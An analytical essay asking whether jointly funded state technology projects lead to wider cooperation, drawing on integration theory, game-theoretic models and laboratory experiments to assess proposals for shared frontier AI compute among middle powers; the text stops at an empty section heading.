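# Do joint technology projects between states lead to later cooperation? The evidence and its meaning for shared AI infrastructure

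## What states might share, and what would count as a lasting effect

A joint project is a facility or technology that two or more states pay for and govern together. Examples include CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, a fusion reactor that China, Russia, the United States, the European Union and others are building in southern France. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that some governments now want to pool their resources in the same way to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the hardware they run on.

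Supporters of joint technology projects usually justify them on grounds of cost, safety or independence. Some also argue that governments learn to cooperate by running something expensive and risky together, and that they leave behind rules or organisations that outlast the technology. If so, a shared AI facility might be worth having even if it never produced a leading model. Otherwise, its computing work would have to justify its cost.

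The question became more pressing for governments outside the United States and China in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. The US government later lifted the restriction, but it had shown that it could impose one.

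### Frontier compute and its price

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Training uses more compute than any other part of development. In deployment, the developer runs many copies of the finished model for its users, which also requires chips.

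The chips are housed in data centres, the largest of which now need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates data centres' size from satellite images, permits and company documents, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the company SpaceXAI, as the biggest, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment. An Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is second with 1,037 MW. The order changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the comparison with a city also holds for actual consumption, though the power estimates can easily be off by about a third.

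New Carlisle had cost about $39.3 billion by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That agrees with the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Methodology* of $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

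The leading facilities also keep getting larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the leading machine in March 2025 had about $7 billion worth of hardware and needed 300 MW. The equivalent hardware at New Carlisle would cost about $27 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. If that continued, the record for power would be about five times higher by the end of a two-year negotiation over a joint facility. The sites already under construction suggest slower growth, since the largest, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, but companies may yet start others.

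Few governments spend on this scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects worldwide. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, attributes roughly 90% of disclosed public investment to ten countries, and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. New Carlisle costs roughly a hundred times as much. The totals also include announced plans as well as money already spent, so the real gap is probably wider.

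Besides finding the money, states would have to obtain chips and build quickly. A handful of firms design and make the chips, and the United States restricts their export. China has the money and the engineers, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. An organisation that needs the consent of several parliaments would also struggle to build as fast as Colossus 2 was built. Work there began in February 2025, the first chips came online that October, and the site had reached 946 MW by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

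A state does not necessarily control the data centres on its own soil, either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which leaves those sites open to American legal demands. A joint facility with its own operator would avoid that problem but would probably still run on American chips.

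All this concerns frontier models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which examined Brazil and Mexico, estimates that a middle-income country can train a usable language model of its own for $8 million to $14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a model may serve schools, courts and ministries well. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that most states can control how they run models and handle data, but only a few can train new ones at the leaders' pace. So the case for pooling is strongest for states that think they need a frontier model, and they should be able to explain why a cheaper one would not be enough.

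### Machine time, laboratories, testing and models

"Sharing AI" can mean several arrangements that require very different amounts of trust. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates eight functions that international bodies might perform, including giving access to AI, supporting safety research, setting standards and developing frontier systems. To judge whether cooperation spreads, it helps to distinguish four things that states could share.

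Machine time is the least demanding thing for states to share. Several states pay for a computer, and each receives hours on it to run its own work, as members of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, do. Hours are easy to count, and they are easy to withdraw because whoever controls the building can shut a user out. Users hardly need to trust one another, and a contract has been enough even between commercial rivals. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use the entire capacity of a data centre belonging to SpaceXAI, which sells competing models.

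A research laboratory requires more of its member states. Their scientists work side by side and take what they learn home with them. Ho and colleagues describe an "AI Safety Project" of this kind, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make such systems safe. They warn that the companies that own the models might refuse access, and that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

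Joint safety testing costs far less than a large computer or a laboratory. States examine AI systems for dangerous abilities and exchange methods and results, as the British and American testing institutes did in July 2026 when they jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The information is sensitive because a thorough test reveals what a system can do with its safeguards off, and sometimes how to make it do so. Testers must also agree on what counts as dangerous, so they have to write something like a common standard before they can compare results. That makes testing a plausible source of rules that others could adopt, even though it involves no large construction project.

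The most demanding option is to train a frontier model together and own it jointly, which is the aim of some of the proposals for a "CERN for AI". Members would have to decide who may use the model, whether armies may, and what happens when one member objects. They would also have to guard the weights. An owner can withhold chips, but trained models, as Sastry and colleagues point out, are easy to share and hard to control. Unlike a state leaving a joint telescope, a state leaving a joint model might take a complete copy with it, and the others could not get it back. In 2023, Ho and colleagues judged that developing frontier AI internationally would only "maybe" help to spread the technology, make it safer or ease rivalry between states.

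These differences limit what we can infer from any precedent. If states shared time on a supercomputer smoothly for twenty years, that would be weak evidence that they could jointly own an AI model with military uses.

### Persistence, spillover and a five-step scale

In a hypothetical example, three neighbouring states build a data centre together and promise in its founding treaty to warn one another before using it to train any model above a certain size.

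The treaty sets up a council with voting rules. The council is an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules or an organisation that governs how states deal with one another. Suppose that after some years the three governments expect the same warning from one another about models they train elsewhere, and a minister who fails to give it feels obliged to explain why. The warning has then become a norm, meaning a standard of behaviour that states expect of one another whether or not it is written into law. If the data centre still runs and all three governments still pay for it, the project shows persistence. If the project also leads them to sign an agreement on, say, medical data, that is spillover, meaning cooperation beyond the project's own task that would not have happened without the project.

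Persistence is the easiest of these to observe, but it is also easy to overinterpret. States may keep paying for a project because they have already spent a lot on it or because leaving would be embarrassing. An AI facility would test its members' commitment somewhat more than a particle accelerator, whose tunnel lasts for decades. Servers and networks account for about two-thirds of the price of an AI data centre and need replacing after three to seven years, so members would regularly have to decide whether to spend heavily again to keep the project going.

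Projects can be placed on a scale of five steps, according to the most that followed from them:

1. The project ends and leaves nothing behind.
2. The project persists.
3. Its rules are copied, for instance when another organisation takes over its voting system or its safety code.
4. Its members make new agreements with one another in other fields.
5. States outside the project adopt its norms.

The steps do not have to come in order. If others copy a project's rules before it closes, it belongs on step 3 even though it did not persist. Outsiders can adopt a norm even if the founding members agree on nothing further. Step 2 involves no spillover, so the claim that joint projects teach states to cooperate needs evidence from step 3 or higher, above all from step 4. The scale does not cover projects that leave their members on worse terms than before, so those results have to be recorded separately.

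A position on the scale describes what came after a project. It does not establish that the project was the cause.

### States choose their partners

Governments tend to build things with governments they already trust and would have cooperated with anyway. Crediting the project with that cooperation ignores this selection effect, which affects nearly all the evidence on this subject and can be large.

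Consider an invented example with 200 pairs of states, 100 friendly and 100 hostile, in which 60% of the friendly pairs and 10% of the hostile pairs will later cooperate on some new matter. Suppose 80 of the friendly pairs and 10 of the hostile ones start a joint project, and that the project has no effect on what they do afterwards.

| | Pairs with a project | Of these, cooperate later | Pairs without a project | Of these, cooperate later |
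|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Hostile | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 90 | 49 (54%) | 110 | 21 (19%) |

In the bottom row, pairs with a joint project are almost three times as likely to cooperate later as pairs without one, a difference of 35 percentage points. The projects caused none of this difference, which arises entirely because most pairs with a project are friendly and most pairs without one are hostile.

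The same comparison can also hide a real effect. Suppose a joint project tripled the chance of later cooperation between hostile states, from 10% to 30%, and the other assumptions stayed the same. Three of the ten hostile pairs would then cooperate instead of one. But the total for all pairs with a project would rise only from 49 to 51 out of 90, an increase of about two percentage points, to 57%.

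Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing pairs of states that were equally friendly beforehand. Among friendly pairs, 60% cooperate with or without a project; among hostile pairs, 10% do, and the apparent effect disappears. This works only as far as researchers can measure earlier friendliness. Alliances, trade and votes at the United Nations leave records, but a president's private decision to improve relations with a neighbour may not, and it could produce both the joint project and the later treaty. Bias can also make projects look less effective than they are, if governments start them to stop a decline in relations.

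Another problem is the small number of cases. Only ten hostile pairs in the example have a project. If each has a 10% chance of cooperating, luck alone would leave none of the ten cooperating about one time in three, and two or more cooperating about one time in four. Real joint projects between rivals are also rare, so a single striking success or failure should change one's opinion only a little.

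## Theory: why a joint project might lead to further cooperation, and why it might not

Knowing how a joint project could lead to later cooperation makes it easier to tell a real effect from a coincidence. Political scientists have argued about the possible mechanisms since the 1940s, mostly with Western Europe in mind.

### Functionalism and neofunctionalism

The political theorist David Mitrany wanted states to set up international organisations for specific practical jobs and let experts run them. He believed that a growing system of such bodies could transform world politics (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005, *Transformations in World Politics*). This approach became known as functionalism because an organisation's function, or job, determines its form and the extent of its powers.

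In 1958 Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, published a more political version, neofunctionalism. He based it on the European Coal and Steel Community, which had put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority. Leon Lindberg applied it in 1963 to the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain in *Neofunctionalism* that Mitrany emphasised changes in public support, while Haas and Lindberg looked to organised interests, officials and the staff of the common institutions. Haas and Lindberg assumed that these people pursue their own interests but can change their minds about what those interests are. They also thought that politicians decide one step at a time, often against a deadline, so an early agreement can commit them to more than they intended.

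*Crises and opportunities* (Pan, 2015) quotes Lindberg's definition of spillover, in which the first task creates situations that governments can deal with "only by further expanding the task and the grant of power". This definition is narrower than the one in the five-step scale, which also covers new agreements that give no common institution extra power.

Functional spillover arises because tasks depend on one another. Haas thought a common market in coal and steel would work badly without a common transport policy, since the raw materials have to cross borders. In a later example from Niemann and Schmitter, the Community set out to let people move freely between its members, but no government wanted to drop its border checks while its neighbours could admit anyone they liked. The members therefore also had to cooperate on visas, asylum and policing.

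Political spillover arises because people who benefit from the first project press their governments for more cooperation. Haas expected this pressure mainly from companies, trade unions and political parties. Lindberg paid more attention to the thousands of civil servants who met in the Community's working groups. He believed they grew used to looking for joint solutions. Both also expected the common institution's staff to broker deals and seek wider powers, which later writers call cultivated spillover.

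Pan sets out Niemann's test for functional spillover, which requires that governments have an original goal they cannot reach without acting in another field. The pressure to act there is strong only if the goal matters a great deal and there is no other way to achieve it. Suppose the members of a shared AI data centre want to train medical models there, but their privacy laws stop hospitals from sending records abroad. They then have a reason to reach an agreement on health data. The reason is weaker if each hospital can train on its own records at home and send only the results. The centre's need for electricity creates even less pressure, because the host state can arrange the supply by itself.

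According to Ruggie and colleagues, Haas linked an organisation's ability to solve problems to how specific and separable its tasks were. But a separable task gives states little reason to cooperate on anything else, which makes it hard to choose a good first project.

### Governments as the deciding force

In 1965 and 1966 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the European Economic Community by keeping his ministers away from its meetings. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete*, argued that such resistance would recur because states reason differently when vital interests are at stake. A government may accept a loss on tariffs today because it expects to gain overall, but gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss on a vital issue. Governments also will not accept uncertainty about where cooperation on such issues is leading. Hoffmann compared accepting that uncertainty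 to Russian roulette, which is "fine only as long as the gun is filled with blanks".

He also doubted that officials could gradually take away sovereignty unnoticed. Governments would watch them more closely as their work approached foreign policy and defence. He expected small states to be more willing to continue cooperating, since economic welfare is a larger part of their politics and they do badly in ordinary bargaining with large states. By this reasoning, a shared AI project among middle powers should meet less resistance than one that includes the United States or China. This advantage would shrink if the members came to see the project as essential to their defence.

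Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, goes further and argues that spillover explains little even in economic matters, with earlier projects playing at most a small part. In his account, changes in markets or technology alter what governments want, and governments then bargain according to their relative power. They give authority to common institutions to make their promises credible.

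Moravcsik's main example is the founding of the EEC, which Haas had attributed to the experience of coal and steel. He argues that governments were responding to trade between industrial countries, which was already growing quickly for other reasons. The French planner Jean Monnet, whose strategy Haas had turned into a theory, expected integration to spread next to nuclear energy and transport. Within a few years, integration in those fields was clearly making no progress. The customs union succeeded, although Monnet had repeatedly asked European leaders to abandon it.

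Moravcsik also finds that governments' positions relative to one another changed little over four decades. Britain and Germany favoured freer industrial trade, and France was more sceptical. This counts against the idea that governments learn new interests by working together, since that should have narrowed some of these differences. He finds little sign that the Community's officials changed the outcome of major negotiations. To do so, they would need information or skills that governments lacked, and he accepts almost no cases of this beyond parts of the single-market programme of the 1980s.

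His argument makes the selection effect harder to deal with. An outside shock can lead states to start a joint project and later sign a treaty, even if they were not especially friendly beforehand. The American licensing order of June 2026 might be such a shock. If several allied governments build a data centre together and later sign an agreement on AI exports, their shared fear of losing access could explain both.

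### Haas's retreat and the later reply

In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, and most scholars concluded that he had disowned his earlier work. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, point out that the text was more qualified than the title. Haas found that the Community had gained powers since its founding and that political integration had not declined overall. But he thought the pressing problems of the 1970s had become global, and that a theory about regions could not deal with them.

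A year later Haas (1976), in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, predicted that governments' attempts to deal with these problems were unlikely to produce any final set of regional institutions. Haas listed three assumptions that no longer fitted how governments behaved: that integration ends in a definable set of institutions, that members put regional partners before outsiders when they have to choose, and that they decide in small, unconnected steps. The assumption about outsiders would be especially hard to maintain in a joint AI project, because its members would probably still need American chips.

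Haas had already tested his theory outside Europe. Ruggie and colleagues report that he coded more than 40 years of labour standards from the International Labour Organization and found few of the effects he had predicted. Niemann and Schmitter accept that the theory assumes democratic members with developed and varied economies. Many possible partners in an AI project do not fit that description.

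European integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, and by 1991 the members had agreed on a common currency. Ruggie and colleagues, who were students or close associates of Haas, endorse the remark that he had been mistaken in thinking his theory was wrong. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet rebuilt the theory around companies and others who do business across borders. In their account, these people want common rules, and the Community's institutions supply them. The rules increase cross-border business, which creates demand for more rules. Removing one obstacle to trade also makes the next more obvious, as happened with differences in safety and environmental standards once tariffs had gone.

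In support of the theory, Sandholtz and Stone Sweet cite studies showing that trade within the Community, lawsuits, legislation and the number of European lobby groups all rose steadily through the 1960s and 1970s, when integration had supposedly stalled. Common rules also advanced furthest in the fields with the most cross-border business. But the same pattern would appear if trade had grown for outside reasons and governments had responded, as Moravcsik believes. The earlier critics may, however, have underrated private actors. In *Forum 33 (2022) on the Importance of the Scholarship of Stanley Hoffmann*, Hymans, Kuru and colleagues (2022) report strong arguments by two contributors that Hoffmann did so.

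The two sides agree most about the European Court of Justice. The court extended its powers even though governments openly opposed this. They could reverse its rulings only by changing the treaties unanimously. Moravcsik accepts that neofunctionalist claims about the court have held up well. The example does not transfer easily to a shared laboratory or data centre, which would normally have no such court and far fewer outside users with a reason to sue.

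Even sympathetic scholars now attach conditions to spillover. Niemann and Schmitter say that a functional problem leads to new cooperation only if decision-makers find it compelling, and that national traditions or domestic opposition may still block that cooperation. Schmitter also names outcomes other than spillover. In "muddle-about", governments keep cooperating without changing the institution, which counts as persistence on the five-step scale. In "spill-around", they create separate bodies for new tasks, which could count as step 4. In "spill-back", they withdraw from commitments. Ruggie and colleagues say that the process becomes harder once voters and parties take an interest, because officials can no longer settle matters quietly. An AI project that costs tens of billions of dollars would attract that interest from the start.

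### Six mechanisms and the evidence for each

The debate leaves several ways in which a joint project might lead to later cooperation. Each should leave different traces in the record.

1. The first task makes new tasks necessary. The later agreement should then remove an obstacle that was holding the project back, and the negotiators' papers should mention it.
2. Staff and contractors lobby for more. A laboratory's scientists want a successor machine, and the firms that built the first one want new orders. Their proposals should come before governments show any interest, and governments should end up doing something they would not otherwise have done.
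3. Legal forms are ready for reuse. Voting rules, staff contracts and liability clauses take a long time to negotiate, so others may copy them. Copied text is easy to find, but a template only makes an agreement cheaper and does not give states a reason to want one.
4. Governments learn how reliable their partners are. The effect should be largest between states that had little experience of each other, and it should be negative where a partner broke its promises.
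5. States accept rules as the price of entry. A government that wants access may agree to inspections or a safety code that it would otherwise reject. This counts as spillover only if the rules also cover what it does outside the project.
6. Each partner would lose a shared asset by cheating. States should then behave better towards one another in other matters while the project is valuable, and less well when it stops being so.

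How much governments learn about a partner depends on how demanding the project is. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner is reliable, and that a reliable state has a 95% chance of paying its share in any given year. If an unreliable state would pay 60% of the time, five years of full payment raise the estimated chance that the partner is reliable to 91%. If the project is so cheap that even an unreliable state would pay 90% of the time, the same record raises the estimate only to 57%, which gives the government little more reason to trust its partner with anything more dangerous. With the first set of figures, a missed payment in the first year would cut the estimate to 11%.

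The mechanisms also differ in how long they last. A legal template or a reputation can outlast the project. A shared asset restrains its owners only while they value it, so an AI data centre would restrain its members only as long as they kept renewing the servers. Entry rules depend on the power to exclude, and exclusion has little effect on a member that already has a copy of the model weights.

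### Relative gains, transfer and exclusion

A project can work exactly as planned and still make further cooperation less likely. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states care about relative gains, meaning what one partner gains compared with another, because today's partner may become tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

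U is the value that a state puts on cooperating, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much weight it gives to the gap between the two gains. Suppose a project brings one state a gain of 1 and its partner a gain of 3. If k is 0.25, the first state values the project at 0.5 and joins. If k is 0.5, the value is zero. If k is higher, the state refuses, even though it would gain from the project and expects no cheating.

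Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to its partner gaining more than it does, to be higher between adversaries than between long-standing allies, higher in military than in economic matters, and higher when a state can turn gains in one field into power in another. Gains in frontier AI are likely to be easy to convert in this way, since the same general system can help a company write software and help an intelligence service find weaknesses in it.

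Many joint projects try to limit differences in what members gain through fair return, the rule that each member gets contracts or access in proportion to what it pays. This rule covers only benefits that members can count, such as hours on a shared computer. Two states may receive the same number of hours, but the one with a strong AI industry will probably get more out of them. Relative gains matter less when many states take part, because a government that stays out to keep one partner from getting ahead may fall behind all the others.

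Joint work can also transfer a capability to a future rival. Engineers who build a machine together learn how to build the next one, and some then take that knowledge back to their own countries. The close contact that is supposed to create trust also passes on skills. To prevent this, members can divide the work and keep the details of each part from one another, but their staff then learn less about each other. The risk is smallest when members share only time on a computer, because users can run their programs without learning how to design the machine, and largest when they train a model together.

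A joint project can increase cooperation among its members while harming their relations with the states it excludes. Suppose three neighbouring states build a data centre and turn away a fourth, which then builds its own with two other outsiders. Cooperation has grown within each group, and a count of joint projects would record two successes. But the groups may now withhold technology from each other and adopt incompatible safety rules. Researchers who look only at a project's members could easily miss this harm, so a fair assessment has to include relations between members and outsiders.

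### How norms spread beyond the members

Step 5 of the scale, at which outsiders adopt a project's norms, needs a different explanation because outsiders have no stake in the project. The best-known explanation is the three-stage life cycle of norms that Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998).

In the first stage, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt a new norm, usually with the help of an organisation that gives them resources and an audience. Once enough states have agreed, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other states then adopt it largely because many already have, and because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. In the last stage, states internalise the norm. It becomes part of law, professional training and routine, and hardly anyone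 argues about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines fits this pattern. Around 60 states supported a ban in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. A norm also needs the support of critical states, those without which it cannot achieve its purpose, such as the states that make or use a weapon being banned. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty.

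A joint AI project could give norm entrepreneurs a base, since its staff could develop a safety test and show that it works. Ten members would still be far short of a third of the 193 United Nations member states, or about 64. Because the leading developers are in the United States and China, a rule for frontier AI that neither country accepted would leave most of the risk in place. The life cycle also describes past successes better than it predicts which norms will succeed, because the many campaigns that never reach a tipping point attract little study.

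### When one agreement supports another, and when it brings it down

Game theory shows how a shared asset could make states more or less reliable in other matters. Suppose two states have agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI models. In each period, each state either keeps the agreement or cheats. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single period each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

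Repetition can solve the problem if the states care enough about the future. The discount factor, d, measures how much they care. If d is 0.7, a payoff in the next period counts for 70% as much as the same payoff now. A low d may mean that a government is impatient or that it doubts the relationship will last. Suppose also that if either state cheats, the agreement ends and each state gets a payoff of 1 in every period from then on.

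A state that cheats then gains G once and loses L in every later period. Those losses are worth L(d + d² + d³ + …) today, which equals Ld/(1 − d). Cooperation can hold if their value today is at least G, which means d must be at least G/(G + L). For the warnings, G is 5 − 3 = 2 and L is 3 − 1 = 2, so d must be at least 1/2.

Now the two states start a joint project worth 2 to each in every period. Either state can steal the project's technology for a one-time gain of 6 on top of that period's 2, after which the project ends. With G = 6 and L = 2, the project alone can last only if d is at least 3/4. The states could instead link the two arrangements, so that cheating on either ends both. A state that decided to cheat would then cheat on both at once, gaining 2 + 6 = 8 and losing 2 + 2 = 4 in every later period.

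| | One-time gain from cheating | Loss in each later period | Lowest d that sustains it | At d = 0.7 | At d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings alone | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | holds | holds |
| Project alone | 6 | 2 | 3/4 | fails | fails |
| Both, linked | 8 | 4 | 2/3 | holds | fails |

At d = 0.7, the project can last only if it is linked to the other arrangement. Without the link, a state that steals would gain 6 and lose only about 4.7 in future benefits. With the link, a state that cheats on both would gain 8 but lose about 9.3.

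At d = 0.6, linking the warnings to the project destroys cooperation that already existed. If the states keep the two separate, the project fails but the warnings continue, because a state that cheats on the warnings gains 2 and loses 3. If they link the two, a state that cheats on both gains 8 and loses only 6. It then breaks the agreement on warnings as well, because it intends to steal the technology and will lose the agreement anyway.

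With these payoffs, linking does harm if d is between 1/2 and 2/3, helps if d is from 2/3 to 3/4, and otherwise makes no difference. The harmful range is twice as wide as the helpful one, though other payoffs would give other ranges. Even a high d only makes cooperation possible, because two states that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat. Governments also may not be free to choose whether to link agreements. After a serious theft, a parliament might insist on ending other agreements with the thief, regardless of the treaties' terms.

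The balance can also shift during the project. If the technology became more valuable and the gain from stealing it rose from 6 to 8, a state that cheated on both the project and the exchange of warnings at d = 0.7 would gain 10 and still lose about 9.3. A link that had protected the project at the start would then end the exchange of warnings too. AI projects are especially vulnerable to this because success makes the model weights more valuable to a thief.

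## Laboratory and field experiments on whether cooperation carries over

Experimenters can avoid the selection effect by randomly assigning people to partners and rules. People who play under a rule then start out, on average, no friendlier than people who play without one, so any later difference between them comes from the rule or from chance. But most subjects are students and online workers playing for small sums, so the results are stronger evidence about people than about states.

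### A rule in one game and behaviour in another

*Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017) reports the laboratory experiment that most resembles a joint project with its own rules. The experimenters put 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich into fixed groups of four, and each group played two identical public-goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, a player received 20 points per round and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the four players. Each point returned only half a point to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would give nothing, although the group did best if everyone gave everything.

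Some groups played both games with no minimum contribution, and their average contribution to one of the games fell from 11.5 points in the first round to 4.3 in the last. In the other groups, one game had a minimum contribution, and anyone who gave less lost all income from that game for the round. The penalty did not affect the second game. In the linked arrangements discussed earlier, by contrast, cheating on either agreement ended both.

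In one version, the experimenters imposed a minimum of 20 points from the start. In another, each member voted for a minimum every round and the lowest vote took effect. The average minimum in those groups began at 7 and reached nearly 18 in the last five rounds. Both versions raised contributions to the unregulated game by a little over 3 points. This effect showed no clear trend under the imposed rule, but under the chosen rule it grew from 1.1 points in the first five rounds to 4.6 in the last five.

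Either the voting or the gradual tightening could have caused that growth. To separate them, Engl and colleagues recruited another 192 students in 2016. Half voted by majority between a minimum of 20 and no minimum. The other half had no vote, and the experimenters imposed a minimum that rose in line with the average chosen by the earlier groups.

| How the group got its minimum | Increase in the regulated game (points) | Increase in the unregulated game (points) | Second increase as a share of the first | Trend in the unregulated game |
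|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, 20 from the start | 11.1 | 3.4 | 30% | None |
| Chosen, lowest vote wins | 8.1 | 3.1 | 38% | Rising |
| Chosen by majority, 20 or nothing | 10.3 | 0.7 | 7% | None |
| Imposed, rising | 8.6 | 2.0 | 23% | Rising |

(For the last two rows, the increase in the regulated game and the share follow from the average contributions that Engl and colleagues report.)

The effect grew whenever the rule tightened over time, whether or not the players had voted for it. Over all 20 rounds, however, the imposed minimum of 20 had a larger average effect than any tightening rule. The majority vote put the full minimum in force in 93% of rounds, yet its effect on the other game was too small to distinguish from chance, and Engl and colleagues could not explain why. The working paper's headline figure of 30 to 40% therefore describes only the two most successful versions. In their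 2021 article, Engl, Riedl and Weber still conclude that such rules generally have economically significant spillovers.

The rule led few people who contributed nothing to start giving. In the unregulated game, 76% of contributions were above zero without a rule and 78% with the imposed one. Most of the increase came from larger contributions by people who already gave. If governments behave similarly, a joint project would deepen cooperation among willing partners but have less influence on a member that joined only for the benefits.

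After the 20 rounds, the students played a single game without a rule, first with their old group and then with strangers. Those who had played under either of the original two rules contributed more when playing with their former partners than the students without a rule did. With strangers, the difference was statistically significant only for groups that had chosen their rule. But contributions were no higher than in a similar game at the start of the session. They had fallen among students who had played without a rule and held roughly steady among the others. Enforcement seems to have preserved the students' original willingness to cooperate by protecting them from being exploited. If so, a joint project with strong rules might look valuable compared with one that lets members free-ride, but much less valuable compared with no project at all.

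The kind of incentive may also matter. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared temporary rewards and punishments in a public-goods game. Fines produced the highest contributions while they lasted, but rewards had much stronger effects after the incentives ended. A shared computing centre that gave extra hours to members with a good safety record might therefore do more for later cooperation than one that relied on fines.

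Receiving a benefit may not be enough to make people more cooperative towards others. Capraro and Marcelletti (2014), in *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, gave some players money that came from another person's good deed and gave others the same amount from the experimenters. Across four comparisons with 572 people in total, the good deed never significantly increased cooperation or generosity towards a third person. This is a reason not to expect much later cooperation from states that only use a facility others built and run.

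### Experience of cooperation and later giving

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether a short experience of cooperation changes how people treat strangers. Their subjects first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. In the cooperative condition, a player who cheated a cooperating partner earned 5, and each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the uncooperative condition, cheating a cooperating partner earned 6, and the chance of another round was 1/8.

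Under the formula for repeated games given earlier, with d as the chance of another round, cooperation can hold if d is at least 1/4 in the first condition and 2/5 in the second. The actual chance was well above the threshold in the first condition and far below it in the second, and players soon cooperated more in the first.

In a laboratory experiment, Peysakhovich and Rand placed 96 people in either a cooperative or an uncooperative condition for less than 20 minutes. The subjects then played a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger who has no say. Those from the cooperative condition gave away 22.7% of the money, and those from the uncooperative condition gave away 9.5%. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 Americans and told them that the recipients had not taken part in the first stage. These subjects gave away 27.4% and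 16.5% respectively, so the effect extended to outsiders.

In a further experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative condition paid more to reduce the earnings of someone who had been selfish towards a third party. Such punishment is better evidence of a norm than generosity is, because a norm survives only if people object when others break it.

These experiments had no neutral group, so Peysakhovich and Rand cannot tell whether cooperation made people kinder, being cheated made them meaner, or both. Contributions fell in the Maastricht and Zurich groups that had no rule, which suggests that bad experiences account for at least part of the difference. The harm from a badly designed joint project between states could be as large as the benefit from a good one.

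The effect may also fade quickly. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games Played in the Laboratory*, Antonio Arechar, Maryam Kouchaki and David Rand (2018) had people play one set of games likely to continue and another likely to end soon. Whichever set came first, people mostly cooperated in the long games and cheated in the short ones. When they moved from long games to short ones, they cooperated more than usual for a few games and then adjusted. When they moved from short games to long ones, cooperation was high from the first game, so a history of cheating did not stop people from cooperating once they stood to gain from it.

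This rapid decay makes present incentives look more important than past experience. Peysakhovich and Rand discuss two earlier experiments with similarly rapid decay and give two reasons not to dismiss the effect. First, people usually live under the same incentives for years, which keeps renewing it. Second, where both mutual cooperation and mutual cheating can last, a brief advantage at the start may decide which one takes hold. The second reason could apply to governments about to negotiate a new agreement while a joint project is going well, but it would offer little help if they waited until several years after the project had closed.

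### More giving without more punishment

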